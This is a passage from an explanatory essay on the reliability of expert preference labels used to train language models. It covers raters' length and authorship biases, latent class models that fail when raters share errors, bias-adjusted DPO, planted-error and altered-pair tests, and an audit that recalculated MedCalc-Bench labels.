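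The extra 50 words mattered almost as much as the label. When the label was the same, the longer document scored 0.37 to 0.44 points higher for correctness. 34 participants rated the longer document as more correct, and 9 rated the shorter one as more correct. Some may have had a legal reason for preferring the longer version, since it gave more detail about where the debt came from. But the result suggests that developers can't remove the influence of length by asking for a correctness score instead of a preference.

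Harasta and colleagues ran the survey in early 2024, when many lawyers had little experience of AI, so the size of the effect could well be different now. They used only one type of simple document, and the large banners may have led participants to guess that the study was about AI. The direction of the effect fits the earlier finding that physicians rated AI answers to the public's questions lower when they knew the source.

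Hiding the author removes this problem only if raters can't guess who wrote each answer. Salinas and colleagues standardised the formatting of the answers and warned professors that praise such as "great question" didn't indicate that an AI had written the answer, because many of their colleagues had written it too. If some professors recognised the AI answers and marked them down, the AI's true advantage would be larger than 75%.

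### Did the professors share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a common professional standard, and did not merely share a liking for AI answers. They looked at pairs of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, that at least two professors had judged. They compared how often the professors agreed with a minimum,

|1 − 2p|

where p is the share of professors who chose Gemini. Agreement was higher than this minimum, which they took as evidence of a shared standard.

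The test is weaker than it looks, because agreement can never be lower than the minimum. Suppose four professors judge a pair and split two against two. The minimum is 0, but two of the six pairings of professors agree, so agreement is 33%, even if all four chose by tossing a coin.

A better baseline is the agreement expected if professors voted independently and each chose Gemini 76% of the time, its actual win rate. Two of them would then agree about 63.5% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Observed agreement was about 65% for hypothetical cases and for questions about legal doctrine, 68% for questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77% for policy questions. Only the policy questions show agreement well above what a general preference for Gemini would produce, which is surprising because they have the least settled answers.

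Other results in the study are stronger evidence that the judges shared a standard. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI answers. If the judges had shared only a preference for AI, the professors' win rates should have been similar. Judges were also more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's when other judges had rated that colleague's answers highly.

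The professors therefore did share some standards, but one of them could be a preference for longer answers. Their standards may also be unusual among law professors. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from the casebook, and the 16 who took part were more likely than the full group to work at a top-ranked law school.

A language model can extend the same standards beyond the original raters. Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick to judge another 42,652 pairs after finding that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. That check shows the model can stand in for the professors' votes, including any they cast because a response was longer.

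### Judging on behalf of a student or a judge

The professors chose answers for students, but no students took part. Their preferences are therefore good evidence of what contracts teachers consider a suitable reply, but much weaker evidence of what a student will understand or remember. A complete and polished answer may save a student from a misconception, or it may keep the student from working the problem out. This is a practical concern because the professors tended not to choose answers with more questions and guidance.

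Salinas and colleagues say their results do not prove better outcomes for students, and they recommend randomised trials within courses. They also cite an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people who read AI summaries remembered slightly less than people who searched the web. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, also says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that how to use the tools to improve learning is an open question.

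Evidence from tutoring suggests that expert preferences can carry some information about students' experience. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Experts also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems in pairs. Students tended to dispute fewer answers from the tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (rank correlation 0.77). However, a disputed answer may be correct, and fewer disputes do not necessarily mean that students learned more.

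Lawyers often have to judge what will persuade someone else, and they may disagree about that. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) showed two law graduates pairs of arguments written by four language models and asked which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.116.

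The task was unusually hard because the judges in all 15 appeals had disagreed with each other and competent models had written every argument. The appeals came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Two graduates are also too few to represent the profession, and experienced advocates might agree more. But developers would face similar conditions if they used preference labels to improve a model that already writes well.

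Both graduates chose arguments by GPT-5.1 most often, so their votes were not entirely random, but they differed on the other models. One chose Gemini 3 Pro's arguments only 33% of the time, and the other chose them 48%. The language models that acted as judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis did not test the arguments on real judges, so nobody knows whether the graduates or the models were better at predicting what would persuade a judge.

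## Errors that all raters share

Premise 4 is that the remaining errors in individual choices cancel out when developers pool the votes. Averaging removes noise but leaves any error the raters share, as in the earlier example of doctors who all lean towards longer answers. Developers could try a more sophisticated method, such as studying which raters agree with each other. Statisticians have worked on such methods since the 1970s, and their results show which errors developers can detect from the votes alone.

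### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reports that one anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

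The method assumes that each patient has a true category and that each rater has their own habits of error. One anaesthetist might often put patients from category 2 in category 3, for example. If we knew the true categories, we could work out these habits by counting. If we knew the habits, we could work out the probable categories. The algorithm, called expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates between the two:

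1. Guess each patient's category from the votes. If 80% of the ratings put a patient in category 2, start with an 80% chance of category 2.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how common each category is, and how often each rater gives each rating to patients in each category.
3. Use those rates to update the chance that each patient belongs to each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

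Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The chance that a patient is in category k is proportional to

(share of patients in k) × (chance that rater 1 gives their rating if the truth is k) × (the same for rater 2) × …

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted the same kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers independently marked whether each X-ray showed thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it, and gave the readers these error rates:

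| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports thickening that is absent | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Misses thickening that is present | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

With these rates, a man has a 27% chance of thickening if only reader 1 reports it, but a 6% chance if only reader 2 does. A majority vote would treat both cases the same. Taking into account who gave each label can improve the final labels. In an example from *Aggregating MA* (EACL, 2021), a computational linguistics paper, the method labelled about 93% of items correctly, three percentage points more than a majority vote.

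### When raters make the same mistake

Multiplying the chances in step 3 is valid only if raters err independently among cases with the same true answer. If one reader misses the thickening in a particular X-ray, the others must be no more likely than usual to miss it. Walter and Irwig call this assumption convenient but dubious. Some patients are harder to diagnose than others, and clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients in the same way. When that happens, the raters agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and the method underestimates their error rates. It may also make a rater who doesn't share the mistake look less skilled.

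This could have happened with the X-rays. Reader 2 looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 made the same errors. Three readers can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent frequencies. The model has seven unknowns (two error rates per reader and the share of men with thickening), so the data can't test its assumption that the readers' errors are independent.

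Suppose three doctors and a pharmacist each mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Only the pharmacist remembers that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

| Number of answers | Truth | Three doctors | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 20 | Unsafe (wrong dose) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 20 | Unsafe (allows ibuprofen with warfarin) | Safe | Unsafe |

The algorithm starts by giving each ibuprofen answer a 25% chance of being unsafe, because one of the four raters flagged it. From these guesses, it estimates that each doctor misses 20% of unsafe answers and the pharmacist wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. An ibuprofen answer can be unsafe only if all three doctors missed it, which has a chance of only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 if they err independently. This lowers the estimated chance that the answer is unsafe to 1.3%, and another round lowers it to practically zero. In the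 final estimates, the doctors make no errors and the pharmacist wrongly flags a quarter of safe answers.

With four raters, there are 15 independent frequencies and only nine unknowns, so a statistician can test the model's fit. Walter and Irwig warn that such tests may have little power to detect shared errors. In this example they have none, because the wrong explanation fits perfectly. If 80 answers were safe and the pharmacist flagged a quarter of them, the votes would divide 60, 20 and 20, as they did. The true explanation fits badly because three doctors who each independently missed half of the 40 unsafe answers would disagree with one another on about 30 of them, and these doctors never disagreed.

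Statisticians have added terms to latent class models to allow for shared errors. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that the data can contain too little information to give a unique answer once these terms are added. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, analysts should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones are likely to err together, but the votes don't provide that knowledge.

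It is sometimes fair to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence that different laboratory methods for reading the same genetic variant made correlated errors. Laboratory methods can fail for unrelated technical reasons. But doctors often learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so it is riskier to assume that their errors are independent.

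### Adding bias to the preference formula

The anaesthetists sorted patients into categories, whereas a preference label compares two answers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, put rater bias directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. They choose an attribute, such as being detailed, and assume that

log-odds that rater k picks A = r(A) − r(B) + θ(k) × [d(A) − d(B)]

Here r is an answer's true quality, and d is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The bias θ(k) is the extra credit that rater k gives an answer merely for having the attribute. If both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the bias cancels.

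Suppose one rater picks a detailed answer over a brief one 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4) and another does so 77% of the time (log-odds of 1.2). Each row of the table fits those choices equally well.

| How much better the detailed answer is | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

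In the top row, the detailed answer is better, and the raters' biases are equal and opposite. In the middle row, it is no better, and both raters are biased towards detail. In the bottom row, it is worse. The second rater's bias is 0.8 higher than the first's in every row, so a developer can infer this difference from the votes, but not the average bias, which they would need to know to tell whether detail makes an answer better.

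Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If we add any number c to the quality of every answer with the attribute and subtract c from every rater's bias, the predicted votes stay the same. The biases can't vary in any other way if a chain of shared comparisons links all the raters and each comparison in the chain has one answer with the attribute and one without. Two raters who judged the same pair face the same gap in quality, so if we change our estimate of that gap, both biases have to change by the same amount to keep matching their votes. The chain extends this change to every rater.

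More votes would make the 60% and 77% estimates more precise, but they wouldn't be evidence for one row of the table over another. More raters would add columns, each with its own bias, and leave the average bias just as uncertain. A given panel's biases might happen to average zero, making Premise 4 true for that panel, but votes of this kind can't show that they do.

The same gap affects the studies of style in the earlier sections. MedArena added bold text to its formula and estimated how much it raised an answer's chance of winning. That estimate doesn't show whether bold text made the answer more useful to a clinician, yet the adjusted ranking treats bold text as irrelevant to usefulness.

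### Removing a bias from a trained model

BA-DPO (bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation) adds the bias terms to the DPO method described in the first section. During training, if a rater is biased towards detail, their vote for a more detailed answer counts for less and their vote for a less detailed one counts for more. The method discards the bias terms after training, so the finished model ideally learns only the quality part.

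The votes don't determine the average bias, so the developer has to set it. By default, BA-DPO starts with all biases at zero and a model not yet trained on the votes. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, most of the shared preference then went into the bias terms, and the model kept using the attribute about as often as before. The developer can instead choose a target, such as having the model use the attribute in half of all answers.

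To test the method on a known bias, the researchers added a signature to each answer in a public dataset, with a first name that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated raters then voted with a planted bias towards women's names and Black names. The table shows how much probability each trained model gave to those names when it signed an answer.

| Model and type of name | Before preference training | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
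|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, women's names | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, Black names | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, women's names | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, Black names | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

Ordinary DPO amplified the raters' bias until the trained model showed it almost every time. BA-DPO removed most of this shift with a single bias term for each attribute, shared by all raters. Using a separate term for each rater produced almost the same model, and the estimated individual biases closely matched the planted ones (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98).

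The test was favourable to BA-DPO because the simulated raters followed the formula it assumes, and the models were close to the right answer before training, since a fair signature uses each kind of name half the time. The researchers also knew the average bias because they had planted it. They found that naming only one of the two attributes left the other bias in the model.

Real votes were harder to correct. MultiPref, a public dataset, has 30,847 judgements by 227 people, excluding ties. The researchers called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. DPO increased the smaller model's average answer from 289 tokens (words or parts of words) to 385. BA-DPO removed about half of that increase, keeping the average between 335 and 341, and it also removed about half of the increase on the larger model.

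Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, because some longer answers may have been better. The researchers compared how well each model predicted votes on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that didn't. The smaller DPO model was 12.6 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed, and BA-DPO reduced this gap to 1.9 points or less. This suggests that the model had learned less of the raters' preference for length, but it doesn't show how much of that preference was a mistake.

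The quality checks can't resolve this question either, because Ferrara and colleagues scored the answers with another reward model, which ranked the versions of the larger model almost exactly by the length of their answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers retrained the small DPO model that had signed nearly everything with women's and Black names, this time without any votes. When they aimed for 50%, the probabilities fell to 50% for women's names and 47% for Black names. Aiming for 30% gave 26% and 23%, and aiming for 70% gave 68% and 66%. The choice of target largely determined the probabilities, and by the theorem each result can fit the original votes equally well if the raters' biases are adjusted to match. The actual signatures matched the target less closely than the probabilities did. In one run aimed at 50%, 69% of signatures still used a Black woman's name.

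A target of 50% is easy to defend for names, but it is much harder to say what share of medical answers should be long or mention a rare side effect. Ferrara and colleagues say that choosing both the attribute and the target involves value judgements, and that the people affected should be involved in making them.

BA-DPO also requires an attribute that a computer can detect in the text, such as length or bold type. A drug interaction that every doctor on the panel has forgotten doesn't qualify, because someone would have to know about the danger to name it as an attribute. The method is therefore better suited to suspected biases in style than to unknown gaps in medical or legal knowledge.

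The researchers suggest estimating the average from a few judgements by raters known to be unbiased. In the earlier example, an unbiased rater would pick the detailed answer 69% of the time if the top row of the table is true, 50% if the middle row is and 40% if the bottom row is. But a developer needs some reason to believe that the rater is unbiased, and the pharmacist's case showed that agreement with the rest of the panel isn't one. Outcome data can sometimes provide an outside check.

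### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a goal and a "planner", the process that turns the goal into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

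Imagine a doctor who picks the safer answer unless the other one is much longer. The choices fit all of these explanations:

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor chooses |
|---|---|
| Safe answers | Well, apart from a bias towards length |
| Exactly the answers they pick | Without any mistakes |
| The opposite of the answers they pick | Wrongly every time |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit that ignores what they want |

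Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Once we have described what the doctor does, the bottom three explanations need almost no further detail, while the top one must also separate the doctor's aims from the bias. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the top explanation gives another that is about as simple, in which the doctor wants the opposite of safety.

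One weakness of this argument is that Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, which depends on the programming language. Another is that they argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They say we rule out absurd explanations, such as that doctors want to harm patients and fail every time, by using assumptions about people that we bring to the evidence, and that these assumptions often work well because people share them.

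BA-DPO makes much stronger assumptions. It assumes that bias is a fixed bonus for a named attribute, so only the average size of that bonus is unknown, but the developer still has to supply that number.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for people who learn from experience. Suppose a treatment works 40% of the time, but a doctor mistakes 30% of its failures for successes. The treatment then appears to work 58% of the time (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). The choices of a doctor who misperceives every treatment this way will look exactly like those of an unbiased doctor whose treatments really have the higher success rates. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which doctor is biased.

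An observer can also detect some biases by intervening. If the observer makes one option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will give it up, while someone with strong confirmation bias will discount the failures and keep choosing it. The test may not work for a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the person already believes. Unlike the people in this test, raters who compare chatbot answers don't usually learn how their choices turn out. Still, the result suggests that developers could learn more by changing what raters see than by collecting more votes of the same kind.

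### When raters want different things

Pooling votes can go wrong even if no rater is biased. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a population with several types of people who score answers differently. They take the population's average score as the goal and prove that anonymous votes can't reveal which answer has the higher average.

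For example, suppose 30% of doctors think answer A is far better than B, by 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, because it mentions a risk they consider vital. The other 70% prefer B by 1 point because it is easier to read. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so A gets 48.6% of the votes. B wins narrowly, although A's average score is 0.8 points higher. A would get the same 48.6% if every doctor very slightly preferred B, but B would then have the higher average score.

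Recording who cast each vote helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. If each doctor judged the pair twice, without remembering the first vote, about 35% of doctors in the divided population would pick A both times, compared with only 24% in the uniform population. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, and partly correct DPO for that variation. The correction is approximate, but it requires only that developers keep an anonymous code for each rater.

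In a mixed population, DPO ranks answers by how often each would beat an alternative drawn from the dataset, so the ranking can depend on which alternatives the developer included. In a test on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

Knowing who gave each label does not solve the problem of shared bias. BA-DPO can use every rater's identity, but its theorem still leaves the average bias unknown. The two results also concern different goals. Shirali and colleagues aim to learn the population's average preference, while a hospital that wants safe advice has to ask whether that average is itself mistaken.

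### Would a more diverse panel help?

Recruiting a wider range of raters reduces shared bias if the new raters lack the bias or lean the other way. If a group of doctors has an average bias of 0.5 towards longer answers, adding an equal number of raters without that bias halves the panel's average to 0.25. Adding raters from another country or specialty who have the same bias leaves the average at 0.5.

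Ferrara and colleagues' simulated panel was diverse in this sense. One third of the raters belonged to a group that leaned against Black names on average. Their votes partly offset the others', but the panel as a whole still favoured Black names, and DPO raised the probability of those names to about 99%. The researchers also tried Group-DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups on which the model performs badly. It removed between 4% and 18% of the shift in the names. Such methods are designed to handle disagreement between groups, and most of the raters agreed with each other.

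MultiPref had two crowd workers and two experts judge each comparison. When one answer was long by the researchers' definition, it won about 73% of the decided votes. Some of those answers may have deserved to win, but the figure gives little reason to think that combining experts with ordinary readers cancels a preference for length.

Even when the new raters do know better, pooling may discard what they know. In the earlier example, one pharmacist spotted the danger of ibuprofen, and the algorithm treated the warning as a false alarm. With two pharmacists who vote alike, the algorithm still accepts the three doctors' labels. With three, the best-fitting explanation switches, and the algorithm labels the 20 answers that allow ibuprofen as unsafe, although the danger to patients has not changed.

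Developers who suspect that their raters share an error should add raters they have specific reason to think don't share it, such as pharmacists for drug interactions or trial lawyers for advice about going to court. They should also keep the new raters' votes separate and read the reasons given when those raters disagree with the majority. If a single pharmacist explains that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin, the doctors can check that claim.

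## Checking labels with planted errors, altered answers and closer review

Developers cannot detect an error that all the raters share from votes alone, so they need outside information. A patient's later health may not be known for months, but several tests give results sooner. Developers can plant errors in answers, alter one feature of an answer to see whether the votes change, repeat ratings under new conditions, or pay experts to review the labels more slowly.

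### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, a developer changes one fact in an answer that experts consider sound and mixes the altered answer into the raters' normal work. For example, the developer might change the warfarin answer to recommend ten times the safe dose of paracetamol. Because the developer knows where the error is, the share of raters who catch it tests premise 2 directly, unlike agreement between raters.

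Physicians can miss many errors when they review AI drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before sending it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately correct the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Choosing between two answers may be easier than editing one, because the other answer may contain the correct information, such as the right dose.

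The test also needs sound answers, because a rater who calls everything unsafe will catch every planted error. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real errors are rare. Half the medical physics calculations in *MedPhysBench* (2026) contained a planted error. One checking method caught 37% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct results, so about 88% of its flags were right. If only 1% of the calculations had contained an error, about 7% of its flags would have been right.

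### Can raters recognise the test?

Data companies have long used known-answer items, or gold questions, to screen raters. The crudest are attention checks such as "What is the third word on this page?" *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that raters can easily tell these from real work, and so pass the checks while doing the rest badly. Better checks resemble ordinary items and do not repeat. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of crowd workers who checked image descriptions, researchers placed three known-answer items in each task of 58 and wrote 11,290 different ones so that workers could not memorise them. Raters can also warn each other about known-answer items, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists collusion as a weakness of the method.

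Honest raters may also stop looking if errors are rare. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a rater who can either accept an AI's output or spend effort checking it. In a simple version, effort e runs from 0 to 1, costs the rater e²/2, and gives a chance e of catching an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong with probability p and each correct result earns the rater R, the rater does best by choosing

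e = R × p

Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. For example, to get an effort of 0.5 from the rater, a developer must pay 5 per correct result when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

Their solution is to make the AI wrong on purpose in a known share of tasks, and pay a bonus whenever the rater corrects one of these errors. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of 10 produces an effort of 0.5 however accurate the AI normally is. The rater would catch half of the planted errors, so bonuses would cost only 0.25 per task on average. The calculation assumes that raters know the odds and respond to them rationally, which busy doctors may not do.

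Developers can create the errors by editing the AI's output, or they can reuse real AI mistakes that somebody corrected earlier. Real mistakes are useful because a rater can usually recognise them only by checking the output. Either way, the test contains only errors that somebody knows about, so it cannot reveal a drug interaction that everyone on the project has forgotten.

### Planted errors as a test of rubrics

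Planted errors can also test rubrics. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one error into each of many AI-written medical answers and leave the rest unchanged. AI graders then scored both versions with the rubrics from three medical benchmarks. The researchers calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. On this measure, 1 means the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means it did so no more often than the altered version. HealthBench's rubrics got 0.599, and the most common result was a tie.

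The warfarin rubric in the first section has the same weakness. An answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol still scores 75%, because no criterion mentions the dose.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics were particularly poor at detecting wrong doses, although reviewers agreed that these could change a patient's care. Adding criteria for specific kinds of error helped, but developers can write these criteria only for errors they anticipate.

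Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against a web search in 380 pairs whose rubric scores had tied. This caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified whether those claims were wrong.

### Altered pairs

Developers can use altered pairs to test for bias rather than missing knowledge. They keep the substance of an answer fixed and change one attribute, such as its length, its formatting or how confident it sounds. They can also change the patient's ethnicity in the question and leave both answers alone. Ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin whatever the patient's ethnicity, so the doctors' choices should stay the same.

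Suppose 200 doctors each compare a different pair of answers, and answer A wins 100 times. Another 200 doctors see the same pairs, except that someone has rewritten each answer A to sound more confident without changing its advice. It now wins 124 times. The win rate has risen from 50% to 62%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase, in percentage points, is

12 ± 1.96 × √(50 × 50/200 + 62 × 38/200) = 12 ± 9.7

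or from about 2 to 22. The confident tone probably influenced the doctors, but the effect could be slight or large. With 50 doctors in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −7 to 31, and the developer could not rule out that tone made no difference.

A more efficient design has the same 200 doctors judge both versions some weeks apart, with half seeing the confident version first. If 40 doctors choose A only when it sounds confident and 16 choose it only when it doesn't, the increase is again 12 points, but the interval narrows to between 5 and 19 points.

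This kind of test can measure the raters' average bias, the number missing from Ferrara and colleagues' formula. The developer has made the two versions of A equally good, so the whole shift is bias. A rise from 50% to 62% corresponds to 0.49 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Keeping the versions equally good is hard. If the confident version replaces "probably" with "definitely" when the evidence supports only "probably", it is less accurate, and the test will underestimate the appeal of confidence. Length is even harder to test because extra words usually add content, which is why the length reversal by Yang and colleagues could not isolate a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer, such as jargon, while keeping length and other features roughly constant. It then collected people's choices on 100 of the altered pairs for each feature,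 to compare with the choices of reward models.

The Czech experiment with authorship labels was a cleaner test because swapping the label doesn't change the document. But this kind of test can only detect biases that researchers thought to look for.

### Searching for features that predict votes

A statistical search can suggest which biases to test. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, searched for features that a reward model had learned to reward. They used a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of chatbot conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. GPT-4 Turbo tagged each conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoiler" features that a model might learn by accident. The researchers then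 fitted

reward score = baseline for the prompt + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

where each x is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates how many points the reward model adds for that feature when the other tags are the same.

Revel and colleagues compared an open-source reward model trained on the dataset with an earlier version not trained on it. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, and the reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore taught the model much of what the developers intended, but the model still rewarded eloquence.

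SEAL analyses reward scores, so it shows only indirectly what people rewarded. In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model gave a higher score to the conversation that people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither version had. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch between the reward model and people to ambiguous or noisy labels. The mismatched pairs are good candidates for a second look, although the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could share a mistake.

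A correlation between a feature and a score does not show bias, because answers with that feature may actually be better. Eloquent answers, for example, may also be more accurate. SEAL adjusts for helpfulness, but only with a yes-or-no tag, so eloquent answers could still be the best of those tagged helpful.

Treating the correlation between length and preference as pure bias can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a rule favouring length reproduced 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians also preferred longer answers. But two methods that weakened the link between length and reward scores also made the scores worse at predicting people's choices. On questions where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

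Revel and colleagues therefore combined the search with altered texts. When they rewrote conversations to sound more positive, the reward model's scores often matched people's choices less closely. If the rewriting didn't change the substance, this result is better evidence that tone itself affected the scores than the regression is. Neither method is likely to detect that an answer left out a drug interaction, because the omission may not affect the answer's style.

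### Repeating ratings under different conditions

A doctor may choose differently after two hours of labelling than at the start. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a lasting change like this a "rater state shift". They focus mainly on distressing material, which they suspect could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They propose an audit for these shifts but have not tried it on raters. Most of their evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts. There is little direct evidence about people who compare answers.

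Companies rarely record raters' moods, so an auditor has to rely on indirect signs, such as how many of the questions a rater has recently seen were distressing, how long the session has lasted and how much time passes between votes. The auditor checks whether raters' choices change with these signs after allowing for changes in the topics, models and instructions. If the hypothesis is right, raters will favor comforting answers more as they see more distressing questions. Stable choices would count against it.

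A shift in some raters' choices could remain after votes are pooled. For example, if 20% of votes come from raters in a changed state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 percentage points, however many votes the developer collects.

Shared conditions also make each vote less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula, the Kish design effect, to estimate the loss:

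1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a group working under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their votes. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters. If it is near 0.1, the confidence intervals in the altered-pair example are much too narrow.

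Labels in a company's records can drift over the day for reasons other than a change in the doctors' judgment, such as harder cases arriving later. A developer could test for this by showing doctors the same pairs of answers twice. One randomly chosen group would judge them at the start of two sessions, and another at the start of one session and the end of another. Suppose the first group reverses 15% of its choices and the second reverses 25%. The extra 10 percentage points would be an effect of judging late in a session. Late judging would have added bias if most of the extra reversals favoured the longer answer, and mainly noise if they went both ways.

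Repeat ratings cannot detect the effect of a condition that never changes. If every doctor is always in a hurry, their choices may be consistent and still favour whichever answer is easier to skim.

### Recalculating the labels in MedCalc-Bench

Adjudication is a second, closer review that settles or replaces the first labels. It is simplest when each item has a correct answer that a reviewer can work out. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a test in which language models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind each label. The audit had three steps:

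1. Five runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for mistakes in each of the 1,047 test labels. At least four runs agreed that 279 labels were probably wrong.
2. Another five runs calculated every score without seeing the original label. They settled on an answer for 887 items. For 286 of these, the new answer differed from the original or was that the score could not be calculated.
3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of the disputed scores without seeing either label, with one physician per score.

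One original label relied on a physically impossible albumin level. GPT-4 had copied the patient's haemoglobin level by mistake, and the notes gave no albumin level.

The physicians agreed with 37 of the 50 recalculated labels and 10 of the 50 originals. The researchers picked these 50 from the labels with the largest disagreements, so the originals were more accurate overall than this result suggests. On the 887 items, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. Gemini produced most of the corrected labels, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would have those mistakes marked as correct.

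Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of labels. The copy trained on the recalculated labels averaged 51.9% on the physicians' 50 items, and the other averaged 38.4%.

Even calculations can lack a single right answer. Many of the questions did not say whether to calculate the score at admission or at discharge. Medical rules also change. The multiplier for converting a daily methadone dose above 60 mg into an equivalent dose of morphine was 12 in an older American guideline and is 4.7 in the current one.

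### When adjudicators find errors everywhere

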